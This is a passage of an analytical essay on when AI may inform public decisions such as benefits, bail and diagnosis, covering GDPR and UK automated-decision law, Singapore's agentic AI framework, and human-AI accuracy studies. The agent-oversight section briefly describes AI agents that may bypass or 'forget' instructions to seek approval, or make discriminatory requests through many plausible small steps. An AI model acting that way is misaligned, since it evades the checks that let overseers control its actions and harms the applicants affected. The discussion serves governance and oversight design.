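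The chatbot always pushed towards the middle, but people who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one next time anyway, so this design leaves open that some of the shift may not be due to the chatbot. The neutral scenarios started at about 5.4, where such a drift would hardly show. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses exclude this explanation. They also infer that participants didn't notice the persuasion, because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but participants could have noticed the persuasion and still liked the chatbot.

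Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the drift problem by randomly assigning 124 people to one of two chatbots. One argued from fixed moral rules and the other from overall consequences. The two groups had similar scores at the start. After discussing 20 dilemmas, each had moved towards its own chatbot's principles, and the groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations in rule-based thinking and nearly 1.0 in consequence-based thinking. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.5 and 0.7. Participants answered the same dilemmas each time, so memory may account for some of the effect, but the study is the best evidence here that a chatbot's moral outlook can influence that of its users.

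Trolley problems differ greatly from decisions in a benefits office. Unlike the participants, a caseworker has training in the decision, colleagues to ask and people waiting for the result. Her office also handles 2,000 cases a month.

### Asking for a verdict or asking for help

The caseworker could ask the AI whether the cleaner should repay the £1,800. Suppose it recommends recovering the money at £50 a month and adds a paragraph about fairness to taxpayers. To check this advice, she would have to weigh the case herself, which is the work she hoped to avoid. If she signs without doing so, she has no reasons of her own to give the cleaner.

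The caseworker could instead ask the AI which facts in the file bear on fairness and where they are. It points her to a phone call in March, when the cleaner asked whether her payments were too high and a clerk told her they were correct. Now inclined to waive the debt, the caseworker asks for the best objections. The AI finds that last year the office made eleven other people repay after the same error. She asks who else the decision would affect, and the answer includes the cleaner's two children and those eleven people. She can check the phone record and last year's decisions in a few minutes. She still has to decide whether the clerk's wrong answer outweighs equal treatment, and she may waive the debt and ask her manager to reopen the other eleven cases.

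The AI influences her this way too. It may leave out the phone call, or list six objections to waiving and only one to repayment. A question can also imply a verdict, as in Landes and colleagues' example, "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" But she can check a date in a file more easily than a conclusion about fairness, and she still has to decide what to make of each item.

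There is little evidence that this leads to better decisions. No published trial appears to have given some people an AI's verdict and others its questions, and then compared their judgements. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest. It had 130 people in Japan judge two trolley dilemmas, then showed them ChatGPT's arguments against whatever they had chosen. In one dilemma 32% reversed their judgement, and in the other 37% did. Reversals were more common among people who had been less confident or had found the judgement difficult, but general trust in AI made no difference.

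So objections from an AI can change people's minds. That could be a good sign, since people who are unsure have reason to think again. But in the dilemma about pushing a man off a footbridge, older participants with lower scores on cognitive tests were more likely to change their answers, which looks less like reflection. No comparison group received objections from a person or just a second chance to answer, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to the AI. Trolley dilemmas also have no agreed answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the people who changed their minds were right to.

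A better test would use cases like the cleaner's, with a fact in the file that any reasonable person would want to consider. Half the caseworkers would get a verdict, and half would get facts, objections and a list of the people affected. The researchers could count how many in each group found the phone call.

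## Choosing which decisions AI may inform

In the cleaner's case, the caseworker did better to ask the AI for facts than for a verdict. Other decisions in the same office are different. Nobody needs to think hard about whether an applicant forgot to attach a payslip. So an organisation has to choose, one decision at a time, how far AI may go, and it has four arrangements to choose from:

- No AI: a person decides, and she sees no AI output about the case.
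- Information only: AI finds or summarises facts but proposes no outcome.
- Recommendation: AI proposes a decision, and a person takes it.
- Automatic decision with appeal: AI decides, and a person hears anyone who objects.

Organizations should choose AI's role separately for each decision, rather than for a whole job or piece of software. "Handling applications" involves dozens of decisions. Even granting and refusing the same benefit may call for different arrangements, because a wrong refusal and a wrong grant cause different harms.

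### Six questions

Six questions settle most cases, and their order matters. The first four cover the decision's severity, its reversibility, its mix of fact and value, and the chance of checking the result. Volume comes fifth because it is usually the reason for wanting AI and would otherwise distract from the other questions. The law comes last because legal duties depend partly on how the AI would be used, though an organisation that already knows the law prohibits the use can stop at once.

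How AI may be used in a decision depends partly on how much a mistake would harm the person affected. If someone could lose her home because of a mistake, she shouldn't have to appeal to get a person's attention, so the decision shouldn't be automatic. AI may still inform it, and a tool that prevents some mistakes is more valuable when the mistakes are worse. But when mistakes are severe, there must be good evidence from tests on real cases that the tool does prevent them.

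Whether AI should inform a decision depends partly on whether someone can undo a mistake, and how soon. An appeal helps only if winning it puts the person back roughly where she was. An applicant who wins after four months gets her back payments, but she may have lost her flat by then. Overpayments can also be hard to reverse, because the recipient may have spent the money before the office asks for it back. Some people may never appeal because they are ill or assume that the computer must be right.

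"Did she earn more than £900 in May?" is a question of fact, while "Would repayment be unfair?" is mostly one of value. Where a value judgement settles the outcome, the office should use AI only to provide information, because a recommendation gives the caseworker a verdict before she has weighed anything. Krügel and colleagues found that people followed such verdicts whether or not they came with reasons. The office can turn values into rules, for example by defining repayment as unfair whenever the office caused the overpayment and the claimant could not have noticed it, and claimants might then get more equal treatment. But whoever writes such a rule is making the value judgement for everyone, and should do it openly and answer for it.

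Whether AI should inform a decision depends partly on whether anyone can find out if the decision was right. A bank learns which of its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Similarly, a benefits office can't tell a wrongly refused applicant who doesn't appeal from a rightly refused one. The office can partly fix this by having experienced caseworkers redo a random sample of files without seeing the AI's output. If the caseworkers can't agree, nobody can say how often the AI is right, and the office has no good grounds for letting it recommend anything.

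How many cases are there? High volume is a good argument for automatic decisions if the earlier answers allow them. If they don't, the office needs more staff or a narrower use of AI, because a caseworker with two minutes per file will mostly approve the AI's recommendations without properly reviewing them. Volume also affects the pattern of mistakes. One AI system may make the same mistake about every self-employed applicant, while mistakes made by ten caseworkers will vary from one to the next. With very few cases, the office may never have enough to test a tool.

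When the answers are mixed, having the AI recommend and a person decide is a sensible compromise only if the person can add something, such as a fact that the AI lacks or the skill to spot its bad recommendations. If the caseworkers can't tell which 200 of the 2,000 monthly recommendations are wrong, their signatures don't make the decisions more accurate. Automating the decisions would at least make it clear that the AI makes them, and it may also give applicants stronger legal rights.

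### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that the organisation must still provide safeguards in these cases, which may include a right to human intervention.

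The SCHUFA case limits how far an organisation can avoid these duties by putting a person at the end of the process. According to *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a consumer was refused credit because of his SCHUFA score. He asked for information about the logic behind the score and for his data to be erased. A court in Wiesbaden then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether SCHUFA had made an automated decision, even though it had only supplied the score.

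In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes two of the Court's reasons. The first is that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The second is that companies might circumvent Article 22 if the score counted only as preparation and the bank's refusal as the only decision.

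The Court's phrase "draws strongly" sets no percentage, and agreement with a system doesn't prove reliance on it. Since the benefits office's AI is right in 90% of cases, perfect caseworkers would agree with it 90% of the time. But if they overrode only 20 of its 2,000 recommendations, at least 180 wrong ones would still get a signature, and "draws strongly" would be a fair description. It is less clear whether the ruling covers a recommendation that an office produces for its own staff, because the Court's reasoning concerned three separate parties: the agency, the bank and the consumer. (The EU AI Act has further duties for high-risk systems.)

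### The British rules

British courts need not follow EU judgments given after 2020, and Britain has since rewritten its own version of the GDPR. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The law blog Inside Privacy quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describing the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

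Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Article 22B restricts such decisions when they have significant effects and rely even partly on sensitive data, such as data about health. The organisation then needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. If it relies on public interest, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law. The organisation also may not rely on "recognised legitimate interest", a pre-approved public-interest ground for using personal data.

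Where automatic decisions are lawful, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell the person about the decision, let her make representations, let her obtain human intervention and let her contest the result. A person whose case had meaningful human involvement doesn't get these safeguards, on the theory that the involvement already protects her. If a caseworker only rubber-stamps the result and the office calls it decision support, the applicant may in practice get neither the safeguards nor meaningful human involvement.

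So a great deal depends on the word "meaningful". In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO says the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where she can affect the outcome
- be able to influence it
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take account of the data and factors behind it

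A person should review every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because some cases will never be checked. Someone who designed the system doesn't count as the reviewer, because design happens long before any particular case, and neither does someone who only enters the data. On this view, a team leader who monitors the pattern of refusals may protect applicants well, but she doesn't make each refusal a human decision.

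The ICO also distinguishes making a decision from applying a rule that a person has already set. A shop that accepts certain payment cards has made its choice in advance, and the card machine only carries it out. Software that uses someone's letting history to assess whether she would be a risky tenant is making a decision. A decision about benefits is clearly significant, because entitlement is a legal right and the amount can determine whether someone can pay her rent.

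These criteria could still change. The consultation on the draft ran until 29 May 2026, and the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice. Ministers can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case. For the intelligence services, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* already has a weaker test, under which a process is entirely automated only if it gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. An officer who had that opportunity but never used it would meet this test but not the ICO's.

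### Employers who thought they had decision support

The ICO found the same confusion in hiring. It spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about software that scores job applicants. In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its report on the study, the ICO says most of these employers believed they were using decision support because hiring managers saw the scores and picked the candidates, but the evidence suggested that many of the decisions were solely automated in practice.

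In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks each job candidate red, amber or green, and a manager can read everyone's answers. She has been trained to review all the scores, but she reads the green candidates closely, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicks the button each time. The same software and manager can therefore produce a human decision for the successful candidate and an automated one for a rejected candidate, which is a good reason to sort refusals separately from approvals.

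The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO doesn't say how many made this mistake, so the study can't show how common it is across the economy. But it does cast doubt on survey figures the ICO cites in a draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). In that government survey, 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported making automated decisions in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support" and infers that true automated decision-making is rare because people remain involved. The recruitment study found that employers often apply that label wrongly, so the survey probably reflects what businesses believe about their systems more accurately than how they use them.

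The ICO lets employers either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate, or accept that the software decides and provide the four safeguards. Either option may be defensible. An employer with 5,000 applicants and two recruiters can hardly manage the first, and would do better to choose the second.

### Approval points for AI agents

An AI agent complicates the sorting because it may take dozens of steps before anyone sees a decision. Suppose the benefits office asks an agent to prepare an application. The agent reads the file, looks up tax records, writes to the applicant for a missing payslip, emails her employer to confirm her hours, updates her record and drafts a decision. A caseworker who approves only the draft is too late to stop the earlier steps, and some of them cannot be undone. The email, for example, has already revealed to the employer that the applicant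 is claiming benefits.

The six questions apply to an agent's steps as well as to its result. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four levels of human involvement. At the first, a person directs and approves every step. At the second, the person works alongside the agent, which needs approval for significant steps such as writing to a database. At the third, the agent mostly works alone and stops for approval only when something fails or before a critical step, such as deleting a database or paying out more than a set sum. At the fourth, it needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

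The IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee everything agents do once there are many of them, so it wants organisations to pick the points where an agent must stop. A revised version that the IMDA published in May 2026 names four kinds:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in medicine or law
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments
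- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database that has nothing to do with the task
- actions for which the user has asked to give approval, such as purchases above a certain price

In the office's case, the agent could read the file and look up tax records without asking. The letter about the payslip is also irreversible, but it does little harm, so a standard text approved in advance would probably be enough. The email to the employer and the decision should both wait for a caseworker. She also needs to see what the agent didn't do, because if it never looked for a second payslip, the draft may rest on half the applicant's income and still look complete. The IMDA warns that a mistake in one step can grow through later ones, which is a reason to require approval early, before the agent builds on a doubtful fact.

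In the framework's example, Dayos, a company that automates business software, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a sample is audited every two weeks. For another 30%, such as corrections to links between systems, the agent finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

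Dayos reports that the switch saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study gives no error rates, so it is evidence that a company can sort its tasks this way, but not that the result is safe. Dayos also puts access requests in the lowest tier because it considers everything in that tier reversible. It can withdraw access that the agent should not have granted, but the person may already have read a salary file, and that can't be undone.

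Lasting approvals have a different weakness. In CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, permission to edit files expires at the end of a session, but permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. An engineer who grants permanent permission approves a type of action, including future instances she will never see. Tencent partly makes up for this by requiring fresh approval when a command looks suspicious. Standing permissions may be unavoidable, but an organisation shouldn't count each later action as the engineer's decision.

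The approval points also have to work when the agent makes a mistake. The IMDA recommends building them into the system where possible, since an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction to ask first. An agent without the access rights to send a payment can't send one, even by mistake. The IMDA also advises blocking actions by default when no supervisor can be reached, which makes the person what Baum and Laux call a gate.

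Even well-placed approval points can miss harm that builds up over many small steps. An agent might ask applicants with foreign names for one extra document, each time with a plausible reason. Any caseworker who saw only one of these requests would approve it. The pattern would be visible only in the later inspections that Baum and colleagues propose. They also distinguish four kinds of failure: the person in charge may give poor instructions, the system may translate them incorrectly, the agent may not comply, or the person in charge may inspect the results poorly. The distinction is useful because a different person may be responsible in each case.

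### Five tasks in the benefits office

Here is how five of the office's decisions might come out. The monthly numbers are invented, like the office.

| Decision | Cases a month | Harm from a mistake | Fact or value | Can anyone check it later? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a missing payslip | 600 | An unnecessary letter | Fact | Yes, from the file | Automatic decision with appeal |
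| Grant or refuse an ordinary application | 2,000 | Months without money, or a debt | Mostly fact | Partly, by redoing a sample | Recommendation |
| Suspend payments on suspicion of fraud | 40 | Unpaid rent, perhaps eviction | Mostly fact | Often, after an investigation | Information only |
| Waive an overpayment as "unfair" | 25 | A debt she can't pay, or unequal treatment | Mostly value | No | Information only |
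| Make an emergency payment to someone who fled home without papers | 10 | A night on the street | Both | Seldom | No AI |

The payslip letter is harmless only as long as it has no consequences for the applicant. If the software also closed the application when no payslip arrived within 14 days, it would in effect be refusing a benefit, and the office would have to go through the questions again.

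Fraud is harder to classify. The question is mostly factual, and an investigation often settles it, which favors a recommendation. But a suspension takes effect before the investigation, and rent may fall due in the meantime. A caseworker can check a note that the claimant gave one address to the office and another to the tax authority, but she can't do much with "87% likely fraud". And if staff suspended nearly everyone above a certain score, the score would be the decision, much as in the SCHUFA case. An office with good evidence that its caseworkers catch false alarms could still reasonably choose a recommendation. The choice matters beyond this example. By November 2025, a British public register listed more than 100 algorithmic tools, including ones for detecting welfare fraud, according to the ICO.

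The waiver is the cleaner's case, where the AI can find the phone call in March but the caseworker has to judge what is fair. For the emergency payment, AI has very little to work with, because the file is nearly empty and most of what the office knows comes from an interview. Ten cases a month are also too few to test a tool on. Caseworkers may well disagree about whom to believe, but a second caseworker's opinion is probably a better remedy than an AI score.

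The office could also handle ordinary applications differently. If the AI recommends 1,400 grants and 600 refusals a month, the office could pay the grants automatically and have caseworkers decide only the refusals, which would give them more than three times as long for each file. But no caseworker would check the grants, so some would be wrong and leave claimants with debts like the cleaner's. The 1,400 grants would also be solely automated decisions in law, because Article 22A covers any legal effect, favourable or not. For the police, Parliament limited the equivalent rule to adverse effects. The office would owe those claimants the four safeguards, and it could not pay automatically on the basis of health data unless it also met one of the conditions in Article 22B.

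## Testing whether a person and an AI decide better together

The benefits office has its AI recommend a decision on each ordinary application, and a caseworker makes the decision. Although each can catch the other's mistakes, the two together may still do worse than one of them would alone. To test this, the office needs to measure, on the same kind of case, how often caseworkers are right without the AI, how often the AI is right without caseworkers, and how often caseworkers are right when they see the AI's output.

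Most trials don't test the AI on its own. Suppose the office's caseworkers get 85% of decisions right without the AI and 89.5% with it, while the AI alone gets 90% right. A trial that compared only the two groups of caseworkers would show that the AI improved their decisions, but not that the office would have made fewer mistakes by sending out every recommendation unread.

A trial that only compares people working with and without an AI can also make a good AI look useless. In 2024, Goh and colleagues had 50 physicians work through difficult diagnostic cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual resources. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, and chance could easily explain the difference. A hospital that saw only the physicians' scores might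 conclude that GPT-4 could add little to what its physicians already knew.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation, where people do better with AI than without it, from synergy, where people with AI do better than either alone. In one experiment it describes, participants identifying fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI. This was augmentation but not synergy, because the AI alone was right 73% of the time. Classifying pictures of birds produced synergy. The AI alone was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

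### What the meta-analyses found

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. An effect here is one comparison on one measure, such as accuracy or speed, so a single experiment can supply several. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But only 171 of the effects included a result for the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

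The g is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual results spread), with a correction for small samples. If caseworkers average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.53 would mean that they average about 75 with the AI. A g of −0.35 would mean that people with the AI score 3.5 points below whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. Because g has no unit, researchers can pool results on accuracy with results on speed. This is also a weakness, because a faster decision doesn't help an applicant who is wrongly refused.

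The 2024 meta-analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI and almost entirely different studies, but its results were similar. Combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). Combinations also did worse than the better of the two when people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). For writing and other creative tasks, the estimate was slightly positive but too uncertain to count as a gain. The benefits office has a stronger AI and two options, so both findings suggest that the combination would do worse there than the AI alone.

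In the 2026 data, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task than when both worked on all of it. Gains over people working alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations, though in 2024 explanations had made no detectable difference. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory because they tested many overlapping features without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the others in their participants or tasks.

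The averages don't predict what will happen in any particular office, because over 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The finding about the AI alone rests on 54 experiments, and the effect shrinks to −0.20 without the eight most unusual ones. Small experiments also reported larger gains over people alone, which can be a sign that those with disappointing results went unpublished.

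AI agents did most of the 2026 review. They screened 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on another developer's model checked 30 more. That agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after a full reading, and found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that two models may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The review's match with their 2024 result, which they reached by conventional methods, is more reassuring.

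### A risk score at bail hearings

Their 2026 review excluded simple predictive models, so it provides little evidence about the risk scores used in courts. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment at first hearings, where a judge either releases an arrested person on a signature or demands cash bail. The assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,891 cases from the trial, in which chance determined whether the judge saw the assessment.

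Mistaken bail decisions are hard to identify because, when a judge demands bail, nobody can observe whether that person would have committed a crime after a simple release. But random assignment should give both groups of cases the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble. The researchers can count how many of these people the judge released in each group. If the judge released more of them after seeing the assessment, fewer must have faced needless bail. The researchers can therefore estimate the difference in mistakes between the groups without knowing the total in either.

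Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in how well a judge decided with and without the AI's assessment. The assessment did seem to influence the judge a little. Decisions matched its recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge couldn't see it and 75.5% when the judge could, so most of the agreement didn't depend on seeing it. When the two disagreed, the recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision. Among the cases where the judge could see the assessment, the judge released 162 people for whom it recommended bail and demanded bail from 70 for whom it recommended release.

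No group in the trial left the decision to the assessment alone, but the researchers knew its recommendation in every case, so they could work out the range in which its results must lie. Following its recommendations would have imposed needless bail on more people than the judge's decisions did. Whether that makes the assessment worse overall depends on how bad needless bail is compared with a release that ends in a new crime. If needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad, the judge alone does better. Below that, the data don't show which is better, but the researchers found no weighting among those they tried at which the assessment did better.

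In this court, leaving the decision to a judge probably did not reduce accuracy, and it spared some people needless bail. The results are interim and come from one county, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. They are consistent with *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, which concluded that AI has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

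### Diagnosis and writing

In medicine, the AI alone has often done best, at least on written cases. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked 97 doctors and trainees, most of them in France, to diagnose complex kidney cases. An answer counted as right if any of the participant's three diagnoses was correct. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4 that they had customised to compare its own assessment with the doctor's and comment on both.

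| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they answered first. The AI alone scored 90% according to the abstract and 87% according to the results section, and neither section reports a significant difference between the AI alone and the doctors who used it. The AI was told to form its own view before considering the doctor's, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so, which would make it less likely to correct a doctor's mistakes.

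Bentegeac and colleagues could tell where doctors lost accuracy because those in the AI group answered both before and after seeing GPT-5's suggestions. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but doctors corrected only 85 of them. Wrong suggestions led doctors to change just one of 69 answers that had been right at first. These doctors lost far more accuracy by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, so a rule against trusting AI too much would have helped them little.

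Written cases leave out much of what makes diagnosis hard. Someone has already chosen the relevant facts and arranged them around a single illness, while a real patient brings an incomplete history and other complaints. Bentegeac and colleagues therefore do not conclude that GPT-5 should replace doctors. Diagnosis is also only one medical task. In a later trial by Goh and colleagues on patient care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not necessarily score higher than GPT-4 alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

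A person and an AI may work better together on writing. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared explanations for simulated end-of-life cases in intensive care. Explanations that a chatbot drafted and a physician revised got higher ratings than those either wrote alone. On a five-point scale, they scored 1.1 points higher for empathy and 0.3 points higher for medical validity than the physicians' own explanations. The researchers rated only the finished texts, so the gain could have come from the draft, the revision or a second round of work.

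### When a decision-maker adds accuracy

For a yes-or-no decision, three numbers determine whether the decision-maker improves on the AI:

- p is the share of the AI's recommendations that are right.
- a is the share of right recommendations that she accepts.
- b is the share of wrong recommendations that she overrides.

She can reach the right decision in two ways. Either the AI is right and she accepts its recommendation, which happens in a share pa of all cases, or the AI is wrong and she overrides it, which happens in a share (1 − p)b. With only two options, overriding a wrong answer always gives the right one. So their joint accuracy is:

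pa + (1 − p)b

The AI alone has accuracy p. The two together do better only if the mistakes she catches outnumber the right answers she spoils:

(1 − p)b > p(1 − a)

In other words, more than half of her overrides have to be right.

In the benefits office, p is 0.90. Suppose the caseworkers accept 95% of right recommendations and override 40% of wrong ones. Of 1,800 right recommendations a month, they accept 1,710 and wrongly override 90. Of 200 wrong ones, they correct 80. They therefore make 1,790 right decisions out of 2,000, or 89.5%, which is better than their own 85% but slightly worse than the AI's 90%. To do better than the AI, they would have to correct more than 90 of the 200 wrong recommendations, so b would have to exceed 0.45.

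The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. If caseworkers still wrongly override 5% of its correct recommendations, they can't beat an AI that is right in more than about 95.2% of cases, even if they correct every one of its mistakes. They would have to override it much less often, and only with very good reason.

The office could make more correct decisions if caseworkers reviewed fewer files. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 applicants are self-employed, and the AI gets 60 of these wrong because it misjudges irregular income. Caseworkers know about this problem and catch 45 of the 60 mistakes, but they catch only 35 of the 140 mistakes among the other applicants. In both groups, they change 5% of the AI's correct recommendations to wrong ones. If they reviewed only the self-employed applicants and the office followed the AI on the rest, it would get 1,838 decisions right, or 91.9%, which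 is more than the AI would get right alone or with caseworkers reviewing every file. The office would also be deciding 1,800 cases automatically, so it would need the safeguards that the law requires for such decisions.

Accuracy also weights every mistake equally. If the 80 mistakes that caseworkers catch are mostly wrong refusals, and the 90 they introduce are mostly small overpayments, the office might reasonably prefer 89.5% accuracy to 90%. It would have to decide how many overpayments are as bad as one wrong refusal, much as Ben-Michael and colleagues had to weigh needless bail against new crimes.

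Researchers can measure these shares in real people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer 16 questions each about skin disease. The doctors then saw the answers and sources from an AI system called CORA and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor switched to CORA's answer 64.3% of the time. When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time.

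Those two percentages aren't a and b, because they leave out cases where doctor and AI agreed from the start, but both can be calculated from the counts that Chanda and colleagues report. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 answers, or 87.5%. The doctors ended up right in 577 of those 644 cases, so a was about 0.90. They also ended up right in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, so b was about 0.34. These were multiple-choice questions, so b here means replacing a wrong answer with the right one. By departing from CORA's answer, the doctors gained 31 right answers and lost 67. CORA clearly helped them, but its own answers to these questions were right more often than their final ones. The questions came from published sets that might have been in the underlying model's training data, so CORA may do worse on new cases.

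A high b usually requires knowledge that the AI lacks. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people hard questions outside their expertise and let them consult GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions. Some participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. This helped when GPT-4 was wrong but gave no advantage overall. *Confirmation bias* also re-examines an earlier experiment in which people using a model did better than either people alone or the model alone. It suggests that participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This is sensible, but it takes no skill at spotting the model's mistakes, and it helps less as models come to know more.

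### If the AI alone would decide better

These results raise a serious objection to the rule that a person must decide. Wherever the AI alone is more accurate, the rule causes avoidable harm. In the benefits office, giving caseworkers the final say leads to ten more wrong decisions a month. In a hospital, it could lead to deaths. If GPT-5's lead over the doctors who used it held for real kidney patients, giving doctors the final say would mean about one fewer correct diagnosis for every five patients.

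The people who decide also make mistakes. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports the economist Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when predicting how defendants will behave before trial. Human review may also hide the AI's faults. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites Ben Green's survey of 41 government policies on human oversight. Green concluded that people largely can't do the oversight expected of them and that such policies create a false sense of security. Margondai and colleagues argue that unstructured human review of a stronger system makes the results worse.

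Defenders of the rule can question whether the AI is better in practice, and in Wisconsin it wasn't. Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a review of studies of language models in medicine, in which the models beat humans in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic or the clinicians more experienced. These results are a good reason to demand evidence from an organisation's own cases before it removes people from a decision. But this argument depends on how good AI is at the time, and most of these studies used models that developers have since improved on. Defenders need a different reply for any task where the evidence favours the AI.

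Legitimacy can be a reason to have a person make a decision even when an AI would be more accurate. A perfectly accurate opinion poll couldn't replace an election, because voters have a right to choose their government. Similarly, someone may have a right to a decision from a person with the authority to make it. This argument is most convincing when the decision depends on values, because there may be no agreed answer against which to measure the AI's accuracy. It is much weaker for a diagnosis, where most patients would presumably prefer the correct one. Legitimacy also doesn't always require a person to decide each case. A legislature can authorise automatic decisions and attach conditions to them, and a decision made under such a law may be as legitimate as one that a caseworker signs.

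Another reply is that somebody has to answer for the decision. Imai (2025), in a talk on the Wisconsin trial, suggested that people keep important decisions for themselves, even when they decide less well, because they may want to hold "someone, rather than something, accountable". That is a good reason to have a named person who must explain the decision and can correct it. But the head of the benefits office could answer for an automatic system, explaining why she chose it and how often it is wrong. A caseworker who signs a recommendation she cannot judge adds little accountability. If the office keeps the caseworker's final say for accountability, it should at least tell applicants that this leads to ten more wrong decisions a month.

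A good trial result doesn't show that people are unnecessary, because trials can easily miss rare but disastrous mistakes. An AI that is right more often than people on average may still occasionally make an error that any competent person would notice, such as a tenfold overdose caused by a misplaced decimal point. If such an error occurs once in every 5,000 cases, a trial with 1,891 cases has roughly a two-in-three chance of containing none.

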